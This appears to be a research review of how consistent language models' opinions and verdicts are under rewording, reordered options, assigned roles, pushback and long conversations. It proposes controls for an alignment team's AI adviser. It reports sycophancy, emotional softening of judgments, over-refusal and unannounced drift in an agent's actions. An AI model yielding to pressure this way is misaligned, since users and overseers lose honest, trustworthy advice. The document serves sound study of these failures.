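An average over 42 questions reveals little about any one of them. If every question had two options, an average of 13% could mean that the model splits 93/7 on all of them, or that it has a fixed answer to 31 and splits 50/50 on the other 11. The results at least partly fit the second pattern. On 53 of the 119 positions, all eight models gave the same response in all ten rounds, either always endorsing the position or never endorsing it, so all the variation was in the other 66.

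The 13% also reflects more than sampling instability. It includes any effect of option order, because the options were reordered between rounds. On questions that allowed several choices, adding or dropping a single option counted as a change. Both features probably raise the figure. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, so the result doesn't show how stable the same models are with it on.

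A second survey in the same study tested the effect of wording. The Primals Inventory is a psychological questionnaire with 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, each scored from 0 to 5. The researchers paraphrased all 18 statements and gave both versions to each model ten times. The models' average scores hardly changed. Across the eight models and four scales, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99 and differed by an average of 0.15 points.

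This is good evidence that the averages don't depend on the published wording, which the models may have seen in training, but weaker evidence about individual answers. Each average pools 5 to 15 statements over ten rounds, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some paraphrases are also very close to the original. For example, one changes "events are happening" to "events happen".

### The same survey after a role or a conversation

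Lopez-Sola and colleagues also repeated both surveys with a sentence at the start of the prompt that gave the model the role of an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The first two roles had no effect on the ratings of the world, and the two tax roles had only small effects. The roles changed answers to the 42 worldview questions more. These changes were smallest for the AI agent and philosopher and largest for the accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The philosopher role made models more inclined to say that reality is spiritual, and the tax accountant role made them more favourable to hierarchical authority.

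A role may change what a model says without changing what it believes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, apparently read the sentence assigning the role as a claim about itself. In all 173 replies recorded under the tax-evader role, it objected that it was not the accountant described and didn't rate the statement.

A longer, 171-word prompt describing a contemplative outlook based on mindfulness and care for all beings moved more than half of the 119 positions. The largest shifts were towards that outlook, which is easy to explain because the prompt in effect supplied the answers. Even so, the models readily adopted a position on free will or the nature of truth without any new evidence for it.

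Conversations had a larger effect than the one-sentence roles. The researchers had two copies of each of six models exchange 60 messages on topics of their choice, then put the survey questions at the end of the transcript. Scores on all four scales about the world rose towards the human average. On the worldview questions, models became less likely to explain the world mechanistically and more likely to say that truth and morality are relative, that nature is conscious and that human action is determined. More positions changed after the conversations than after the instructions alone, so the exchange itself contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5, which took part in the conversations but not in the main survey, answered all 42 questions in a fresh conversation and declined all 42 after its dialogue.

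The topics of these conversations were not neutral, and several models drifted into expressions of gratitude and meditative language. The AI company Anthropic had already reported this tendency in its own models and named it "spiritual bliss". After writing pages in this style, a model may endorse a conscious nature simply because that continues the text. But conversations that never reached this state also moved answers towards moral relativism and a conscious nature. Each model took the worldview survey after only one conversation, so it is unclear how much a different conversation would have changed the result.

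The study also measured how often models responded safely to harmful scientific requests. Across combinations of model and prompt, a shift towards moral relativism correlated at 0.66 with a rise in safe responses. This hints that such shifts go beyond words, because stated answers look more like views if behaviour changes with them. However, the correlation was the strongest of 39, and the researchers didn't correct for having picked it. The same shift also correlated at 0.53 with refusals of harmless requests, so part of the link may just be a general tendency to refuse.

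### Whether opinions are less stable than facts

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the two kinds of question. They tested models from four families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on three sets of questions with fixed answers (two tests of academic knowledge and one of cultural knowledge) and three sets about politics and values. They made seven kinds of change to each question and ran the models at temperature 0. They measured the share of variants that produced the most common answer, so a score of 1 means that the answer never changed.

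| Change | Questions with a fixed answer | Questions of opinion or value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout (spacing, separators, capitals) | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels (numbers or symbols for A, B, C, D) | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
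| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Averaged over all seven changes, the score is 0.849 for questions with a fixed answer and 0.787 for opinions, which suggests that opinions are less stable. Most of the difference comes from how the options appear on the page. The three changes to order, layout and labels give averages of 0.73 for fixed-answer questions and 0.61 for opinions, while the four changes to wording give 0.94 and 0.92.

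The figures for option order may be misleading. Kamal and colleagues write that they tracked the correct answer when they reordered the options of factual questions, but they don't say whether they matched answers to reordered opinion questions by content or by letter. If they matched by letter, a model that always chose "agree" would look unstable whenever "agree" moved from A to D. The score of 0.485 on factual questions is also suspiciously low, since a model that finds the right option in every order should score 1. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so a smaller gap remains.

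There are two further reasons for caution about the paper's claim that opinion surveys show the largest effects across all models. On a scale of agreement, a step from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer, and factual questions have no equivalent to this. Also, the test statistics that the paper gives for each set of questions are identical to those it gives for Gemma alone, presumably by mistake, so they can't support a claim about all models.

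Rewording can also change a model's answers to questions that have right answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and found that a model's overall accuracy usually changed little, because it gained roughly as many correct answers as it lost. Its answers to individual questions changed much more. In the worst cases, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording for more than 23% of questions. Models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly when they failed on others, so they had the knowledge but didn't reliably retrieve it.

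Some apparent instability comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation arose because the scoring software marked correct answers as wrong when a model phrased them in a form the software did not accept. The variation fell substantially when a language model judged the answers instead. This scoring problem matters most for open-ended answers, and less when a model picks from a short list and the software can reliably tell which item it picked.

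### Answer scales and the order of options

Survey researchers expect a respondent to give the same opinion whether the scale runs from "strongly agree" down or from "strongly disagree" up. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same, using 1,235 opinion-poll questions from the OpinionQA collection. They wrote five new versions of the answer scale for each question, put the options in six orders, and labelled them in four ways. They ran eight open-weight models from four families, including *base* models, trained only to continue text, and *instruction-tuned* models, trained further to follow requests.

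The base models favoured options near the top of the list, changed their answers depending on the labels, often failed to answer in the required format, and sometimes gave the opposite opinion when only the scale changed. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B varied more between rounds than the instruction-tuned version, so they gave it twenty rounds instead of ten.

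Kandlinger and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models became more consistent under random ordering when the options had no labels. They attribute this to a conflict in linking symbols to content. A model that has to answer "B" must first work out which opinion B stands for in that list, and any general preference for the letter B can interfere. A model that writes out "somewhat agree" skips that step. The alignment team could remove this source of error simply by asking for the name of the experiment instead of a letter.

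*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports the same kind of sensitivity in a survey about cultural values, where models' answers changed a great deal when the scale was reversed or the required answer format changed. Its second task is closer to a research judgment. Models either compared different versions of a cover letter or rated each one separately, with and without reasoning, and their preferences also varied greatly with these choices. A team that asks a system to score Experiment A and Experiment B out of ten may therefore get a different ranking from a team that asks which is better.

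A model's apparent opinions can be largely a preference for answer options in certain positions or with certain letters. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, mentions earlier work in which correcting for option order and labels moved models' answers towards an even spread over the options. A model with this preference fails the first of two criteria that Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) set for attributing a political worldview to a model, which requires it to assess a political statement the same way however the statement is worded.

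### Paraphrases that may change the question

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, wrote 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education with the help of a language model, and five paraphrases of each. They gave the questions and paraphrases to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B at temperature 0, and allowed only the answers "Yes", "No" and "Neither". For the three most consistent models, about 90% of the answers matched the majority answer to the same question.

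This measure averages how far the answers to each question agree. A question with one dissenting answer out of five scores 80%, and one with more mixed answers can score as low as 40%. DeepSeek Reasoner's average of 91% could therefore mean that the verdict changed on anywhere from 15% to 45% of the questions, rather than one in ten. A researcher who wants to know how often rewording can alter the advice needs the share of questions with at least one change.

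Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, separates the models more sharply. It was between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The last two probably said "Yes" to nearly everything, which would make their answers match whatever the question was. They also agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each of the other models on fewer than half of the prompts, but its high kappa shows that its own answers were still stable.

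The remaining variation counts as instability only to the extent that the paraphrases keep the original question's meaning. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases ask whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", and whether students should have a right to attend without paying. Someone could sensibly support free tuition as a policy and deny that anyone has a right to it. "Without financial burden" might also cover rent and food. Alhetelah and Ahmad corrected about 7% of the paraphrases by hand, but only one of them did the checking, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

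Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, partly avoid this problem by using changes with a predictable effect. They replaced words in yes-or-no questions with synonyms or antonyms, or added phrases that invite agreement. Replacing "better" with "worse" in "Is Experiment A better than B?" should turn a yes into a no, unless the two are equally good. Many models failed on such reversals, and many said "Yes" more often when the question included a phrase inviting agreement. These phrases add no evidence about the subject, so a consistent adviser should ignore them. A model biased towards "Yes" can seem stable under ordinary paraphrases, because they don't reverse the question, but contradict itself when asked the opposite question.

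### Telling the same story in a different way

The studies so far used questions of one or two sentences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. These texts are detailed and at least 1,000 characters long, so they resemble a description of two experiments more closely than a survey question does. The study had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B assign fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or request more information.

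The researchers had each original text judged three times at temperature 0.4, and the three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of the texts. They then had another model edit the texts. Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Adding a short cue such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" flipped 10.8%, although such a cue might count as weak evidence.

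Small edits probably have a slight effect of their own, at least for the steadier models, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such edits do little more than resampling does. The 8.3% can't be compared directly with the flip rate, because it counts any disagreement among three verdicts, whereas a flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of the original three. With two possible verdicts, sampling alone would cause between a third and two thirds as many flips as disagreements, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. GPT-4.1, for example, gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of the original texts, yet 7.3% of its verdicts flipped after a small edit.

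Changing the point of view shifts the answers more than sampling can explain, but the shift may be partly reasonable. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited texts and found the central conflict intact in all of them. Even so, a first-person narrator has an interest in the outcome, and a careful reader discounts the story accordingly. The alignment team would face the same issue if it wrote "we plan to run Experiment A" in one prompt and "a team plans to run Experiment A" in another.

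Changes to the instructions had effects of similar size or larger. On 100 unedited texts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. This move changed the fewest verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11%) and the most for GPT-4.1 (39%), even though GPT-4.1 was the most stable of the four models when the prompt stayed the same. Stability across repeats of the same prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will react to a new set-up.

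Disagreement among repeated answers is a somewhat better guide to which questions are fragile within one model. The researchers measured how mixed fourteen repeated verdicts were on each of 200 texts, then checked how often edits to the text flipped a separate original verdict. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. If the alignment team's system splits its recommendations on a single prompt, rewording is likely to change them too, but unanimous recommendations are only weak evidence that they would survive rewording.

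Models designed to reason at length were not clearly steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and changes to the instructions still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. In many replies these models checked or reconsidered their first conclusion. They did this most often on the conflicts where verdicts were least stable, which suggests that the difficulty of the conflict caused both the reconsidering and the instability.

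### Answers that exist only because someone asked

Nearly all these experiments require a choice from a fixed list, which can produce a stable answer even when the model has no basis for choosing. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), which is about simulating societies with language models, includes the question "Would you rather vote for Bob or John?" with no information about either candidate and only the two names allowed as answers. John received 69% of the answers when his name came second and 72% when it came first. This preference survives a change of order and would count as stable in most of the studies above, but it most likely reflects how the two names appear in the training text.

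Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave models the Reddit texts without any instructions or list of verdicts. The models mostly responded with sympathy and practical advice, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict, compared with 2% or fewer when the prompt required one after an explanation or when the instructions were in the system prompt. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 55% of the verdicts differed from those under the standard instructions. Some of that difference may be classification error, because another model classified the free-form replies, and two people who classified a sample of them agreed on only 66%.

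Researchers who infer a model's opinion from the probabilities of "A" and "B" can miss that the model would decline to choose. Moore and colleagues, who found mostly good consistency scores for large models, acknowledge that both probabilities may be tiny compared with that of declining. If so, a ratio of 9 to 1 between A and B describes a choice that the model would almost never make in conversation.

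Adding an option such as "Neither" only partly solves the problem. Alhetelah and Ahmad included one, but their instructions also described the model as "a strict yes-or-no answerer", which probably discouraged it from choosing that option. The alignment team could first describe the two experiments and ask an open question about what to do next, then put the forced choice in a separate conversation. If the system rarely expresses a preference unless it is forced to choose, a stable answer to the forced question is weak evidence that it holds a view.

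### From opinions to research judgments

Research verdicts could be either more or less stable than the opinions in these surveys. A research question usually comes with evidence, such as the cost of each experiment and the results of earlier ones, which may make a verdict more stable than an opinion about human nature. But a new research question lacks the long public record of familiar controversies. A model has been trained on thousands of arguments about free tuition, which may give it a standard answer, but probably on none about whether to choose Experiment A or Experiment B.

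Kamal and colleagues, Alhetelah and Ahmad, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used short questions and either temperature 0 or models with extended reasoning switched off, apart from DeepSeek Reasoner. But someone who consults a system about research is likely to write several paragraphs, let it reason for minutes and ask for a recommendation in prose. Longer reasoning may let a system correct for an odd phrasing, but it also creates more points where two replies can diverge. The surveys can't show which effect is larger.

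The kinds of manipulation that mattered in these studies carry over to questions about research better than the percentages do. Changing the order of options, the answer format or the position of the instructions often had more effect than a careful paraphrase, and researchers can easily make these changes without noticing. Two members of the alignment team might describe the experiments in identical words, but one might ask for a ranking and the other for reasons followed by scores. If they get different recommendations, they are likely to look for the cause in their descriptions, though these studies suggest that wording is the least likely cause.

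## Experiments that change the conversation

A user may give the AI system a good reason to change its verdict during a conversation, whereas repeating or rewording a question adds no such reason. How often the verdict flips after pushback is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how far it should have moved.

### When a change of mind is justified

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which *BASIL* (2025) uses to assess whether language models revise their beliefs rationally. The rule combines a prior credence with the weight of the new evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a credence of 0.7 becomes 7 to 3:

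odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose the alignment team's system has a credence of 0.7 that Experiment A would be more informative than Experiment B. If a user routinely asks "are you sure?", the question is equally likely whether or not A is better, so the fraction is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.7. Now suppose the user points out a weakness in A's design that would be three times as likely to turn up if A were the worse experiment. The odds fall to 7 to 9 and the credence to about 0.44, so the system should now recommend B.

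Evidence should reverse a verdict held with credence 0.7 only if it is more than 2.3 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. For a credence of 0.95, it has to be more than 19 times as likely. A system should therefore change its mind more readily on questions where it is nearly undecided. A challenge can be evidence even if it comes with no argument. If a well-informed colleague asks "are you sure?" twice as often about bad recommendations as about good ones, the question should lower a credence of 0.7 to 0.54, which is not low enough to reverse the recommendation.

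Bayes' rule doesn't cover changes of view that come from thinking for longer, but researchers can check whether those changes are corrections when the questions have known answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose a different test for changes prompted by evidence. They count an update as justified if the support available at the time warranted it, even if the new answer is wrong, because good evidence can mislead.

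### Pushback without new evidence

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano about 3,000 math word problems, then sent the same follow-up nine times in a row. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points, and "You are wrong" lowered it by about 12. As a control, they repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini without any challenge, and accuracy moved by less than 3 points, so the challenges caused most of the loss, not the length of the conversation. Both models are old and small, and the larger GPT-4o lost less.

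The researchers describe this process with a simple formula. If a model abandons a fixed share of its right answers and corrects a fixed share of its wrong ones after every challenge, its accuracy settles at

long-run accuracy = share corrected ÷ (share corrected + share abandoned)

For example, a model that starts at 70% and, at each challenge, abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 15% of its wrong ones drops to 67.5% after one challenge and eventually to 60%. This eventual accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so enough challenges would erase the advantage of a higher start. The formula also explains why GPT-4.1 nano gained about 2 points on a very hard test where it began at roughly 10%. A model that is nearly always wrong can improve by switching answers at random, so a rise in accuracy after pushback doesn't prove that the model corrected itself by reasoning.

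The same caution applies to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which reports that two small models gave up right answers about 42% of the time under pushback, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 12% to 14% of the time. The figures show that pushback did harm, but not that the models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. On a question with four options, a model that dropped 42% of its wrong answers and chose at random among the other three would also move to the right answer only 14% of the time.

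Huang and Zhang (2026) used a more careful design in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed a question, the model's own answer and one line from a user, then asked for the answer again. The control was the same transcript without the user's line, so the difference in how often the answer flipped measures the effect of that line alone. They tested eleven recent commercial models on 240 short moral stories, comparing lines that asserted the opposite verdict with lines that questioned the answer without proposing another. The table gives the rise in the flip rate, in percentage points, for four of the models.

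| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The ranking of ten of the models under one kind of line was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other. Conversational stability is therefore not a single quantity, so a team that tests its system only with "are you sure?" could badly misjudge how it will respond to a confident colleague.

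The opposing opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on average where the model's own repeated answers were split. The Bayesian standard allows for some of this, since weak evidence can tip a near-even credence. It is harder to justify the 17.5-point rise for Claude Sonnet 5 on stories where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed. But unanimous answers don't guarantee a high credence, since a decisive system may give the same answer every time with a credence only just above its threshold.

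Moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions about the value of a counter after many steps of a simple program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. At least 85% of those recalculated replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without visible work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. An ordinary flip rate would count both models as unstable, although the first was revising its answer by reasoning and the second was yielding to pressure. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning off, so the balance between revising and yielding may differ in systems that reason at length before every reply.

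### Whether the speaker matters

A system that adopts a user's mistaken claim may be trying to please the user, or it may give too much weight to any claim in its context. To separate these explanations, Shapira and colleagues took factual multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models, two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5, followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible expert or reference work than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher.

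This is roughly the pattern that Bayes' rule requires. A model with a credence of 0.7 in one of two options should lower it only to 0.61 if a source that is right 60% of the time picks the other option, but to 0.21 if the source is right 90% of the time. The models also shifted by similar amounts whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, so a tendency to please the reader explains little of the effect. The models still erred by giving a user's unsupported belief more weight than the same belief from a neutral third party.

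The same experiments show that a model with a low flip rate can also resist credible sources. In a further test, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those questions the claim it was shown favoured the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much more stable under pressure from a user, but a credible source changed its answer only slightly more often. The gap between the two rates was 6 percentage points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5. An ideal adviser would rarely adopt unsupported claims and usually adopt credible ones, and neither model did both.

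Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept the argument the same and varied how it was presented. They collected pairs of conflicting answers from different models, with the reasoning behind each, and arranged for the tested model's own answer to be right about half the time. The model saw the rival answer either as a user's reply to its own answer or alongside its own in a single prompt. It accepted the rival answer more often as a user's reply. Better reasons can't explain the difference, since the content was the same, but the design varies when the argument appears as well as who makes it.

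They also found that a rebuttal with detailed reasoning was more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can't identify misleading arguments in advance. But casual remarks with little or no justification also persuaded more than formal critiques, even though a casual tone is not evidence. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models with arguments for wrong answers and reports that they changed their answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics. Choosing between research projects is probably more like the first three, because the system can't settle it by checking a calculation.

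### Emotional context

A user's mood is irrelevant to whether they acted badly, so telling a model about it is a fairly clean test of yielding. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 200 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, and 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. Seven models first evaluated each post as if an unnamed person had written it, then replied to the same text as if the user had written it.

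When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it dropped that judgment or withheld it from the user in 28% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audience, because the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post. That difference alone softened verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

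The emotional manipulation avoids this problem because both versions being compared address the user. One also mentions, in the system prompt or an earlier message, that the user has recently felt sad, lonely, distressed, happy or something similar. This information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of softened or withheld judgments on the personal conflicts by 17 to 25 points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across the models. The models often gave non-committal replies instead of openly agreeing, so counting only reversed verdicts would miss much of the change.

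For the alignment team, the analogous test would add a sentence such as "we have spent three exhausting months preparing Experiment B". The months of preparation might be relevant, because B may now take little further work to run. The exhaustion doesn't affect how much the team would learn from B, so the two details should go into separate prompts.

### Arguments for and against the same claim

In *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025), four models rated 62 political statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), both alone and with an argument for or against them. Average ratings mostly moved in the direction of the argument. When the argument was part of the first prompt, Mistral's average moved from −0.28 to 0.79 with supporting arguments and to −0.58 with opposing ones. A listener may reasonably move towards a new argument, so this result doesn't distinguish revision from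 yielding. In the same set-up, Llama 3.2's average rose from −0.31 to 0.07 even with opposing arguments, which suggests that something besides the arguments affected its ratings.

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) extended the method to whole conversations. They tested 13 assistants on 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, with another model playing a user who was undecided, in favour or against. The user either pressed for an opinion over five messages or argued a side without asking for the assistant's opinion. A judge model classified the assistant's last reply. An assistant counted as mirroring the user on a topic if it endorsed the claim to a supporter and rejected it to an opponent.

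The median assistant mirrored the user on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34% to 95%, while Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%. Chance can't account for most of this mirroring, even though each combination had only one conversation. An assistant that chose at random between endorsing and rejecting would mirror both users on a quarter of topics and contradict both on another quarter. But when the users argued, every assistant except Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely contradicted both.

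Each assistant heard only one side in each conversation, so some movement might be reasonable. But an advocate will produce arguments whichever side is right, so a user's good points are weak evidence for a claim unless they are better than one would expect if the claim were false. Some assistants also stopped defending the scientific consensus on vaccines, climate change or evolution after five messages of argument, and it is more likely that they yielded than that they had good reason to change their views. When an assistant began without a position, the simulated user's skill made little difference to the outcome, which also suggests that the assistant wasn't weighing the arguments closely. However, the judge looked at whether the assistant conceded the user's points, so it may have counted some polite concessions as agreement.

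*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. Their decisions agreed only slightly with those of the real posters, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. Half of the replies had changed the real poster's view, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of all replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%.

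This design doesn't separate reasoned revision from yielding. People may change their minds because of a confident tone or an emotional appeal, so a model that weighed evidence perfectly would still sometimes disagree with them. The models were also playing someone else and had no verdict of their own to defend. It is still worth following up the finding that replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post's were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to the models. If new words are a rough sign of new considerations, the models were responding less to the replies that were more likely to contain evidence.

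### Long discussion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured what models said and did before and after extended discussion, reading or web research. In some tasks, two models spent up to ten rounds discussing moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. They either debated from opposite sides, or one tried to persuade the other with a set technique such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In others, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched their authors on the web, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

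To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the choice of action or software tool implied a position. For instance, a model might state a view on veganism and then have to choose a restaurant. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed for the two models that the researchers examined most closely and included in every experiment.

| Activity | GPT-5, statements | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, statements | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
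|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Web research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The models' actions changed as well as their statements, so the shifts were more than polite phrasing. But they changed by different amounts, and the totals can't be used to tell whether a model's actions changed on the same questions as its statements. In the persuasion task, statements changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

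These percentages include changes that would have happened if the researchers had simply asked again. The reading results suggest that this matters. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its answers after reading, but the net political movement was only about 4.5 points, whether the texts were conservative or progressive. If the share of changed answers was similar for both kinds of text, roughly 11% of answers moved one way and 7% the other. Much of the change was therefore not a consistent shift in one direction.

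To test whether the models were responding to information, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question in a subset of texts and topics. When Grok 4 read conservative texts, 90% of its answers shifted, both with the full text and with 200 sentences blanked out. They conclude that the general framing of the text drives the effect. However, a book can make its case in many more than 200 sentences, and giving Grok 4 only the related sentences from those texts also shifted 77% to 90% of answers. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from framing and how much from argument. The debate results don't show this either, because nobody measured how strong the arguments were.

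### Controls that would separate revision from yielding

The most direct control is to present equally strong arguments on both sides. Their strength is hard to match in prose, but easier if each piece of evidence has a stated reliability. The alignment team could tell its system that a pilot study with a 75% record of accuracy favours B, which divides the odds on A by three. A second, independent pilot with the same record that favours A multiplies them by three. The two cancel, so a system that began with a credence of 0.7 in A should return to 0.7.

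The team should then reverse the order of the two pilots. A system that follows Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion either way, because multiplying the likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. If the system instead recommends whichever option's pilot comes last, it is following the latest message.

To test whether a conversation changes the verdict even without an argument, the team might replace a 2,000-word case for B with 2,000 words of irrelevant text, for example about booking laboratory equipment. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses a smaller version of this control, with neutral messages that ask the model to reply with a single word such as "ready". If verdicts change as much after the irrelevant text as after the case for B, the content of the case had no effect. Results like Llama 3.2's drift towards agreement in Kaur's experiment need this check.

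Finally, the team can ask again in a fresh conversation, including a neutral summary of any new evidence but leaving out the pushback, who the speaker was and the earlier verdict. If the system still recommends B, the evidence probably changed its verdict, but if it goes back to A, the conversation probably did. The team needs several fresh replies because a single one may differ by chance.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) combines several of these ideas in four conditions: no second message, pressure from the user without evidence, a reference note containing evidence, and the same evidence presented as the user's own claim. The second condition measures whether the model yields to pressure, the third measures whether it updates on evidence, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of who presents the evidence. The alignment team could copy this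 design with little effort.

### Drift in an AI researcher that works for days

None of these experiments followed a system through days of research in one context or followed several copies working from shared notes, so the points below are inferences from shorter tests on other subjects.

An AI system doing research may change what it does before it changes what it says. In Geng and colleagues' web research task, the closest to this setting, GPT-5 changed under 2% of its stated positions but about 10% of its actions. Some of that may be noise. But a supervisor who only asks the system every evening whether it still ranks option A first could miss that it has gradually moved the budget in its plan to option B.

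The opposite risk is that a model sticks with an early verdict because it is already in the transcript. Huang and Zhang inserted answers that went against a model's usual verdict, then asked again without any pressure. The models returned to their usual verdict only about half as often as they would have given it when answering fresh, and even less often when the inserted answer came with a rationale. A system that picks B three times in ten might happen to pick it on the first morning and then recommend it all week, so its verdicts would look stable even though they depended on one random draw.

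Notes from other copies can make this worse. Suppose each copy recommends A with probability 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if B is better. Three independent recommendations of A would raise the credence that A is better from 0.5 to 0.93. If the second and third copies had read the first one's note and repeated it, the three notes would count as one piece of evidence, and the credence should rise only to 0.7. Even copies that never read each other's notes aren't fully independent, because they share training and tend to make the same mistakes.

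Some evidence suggests that models don't make this correction. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted their initial answers. Rephrased versions of one piece of evidence changed answers more often than distinct pieces did, 75.6% against 63.7% of the time for one Gemini model. Distinct evidence changed answers more often only when there were one or two documents. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related problem for human users. If an assistant generates examples by assuming that the user's hypothesis is true, even a perfectly rational user who takes them for independent evidence will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. A copy of a model is in much the same position when it reads a colleague's list of reasons for A that was written after the colleague had chosen A.

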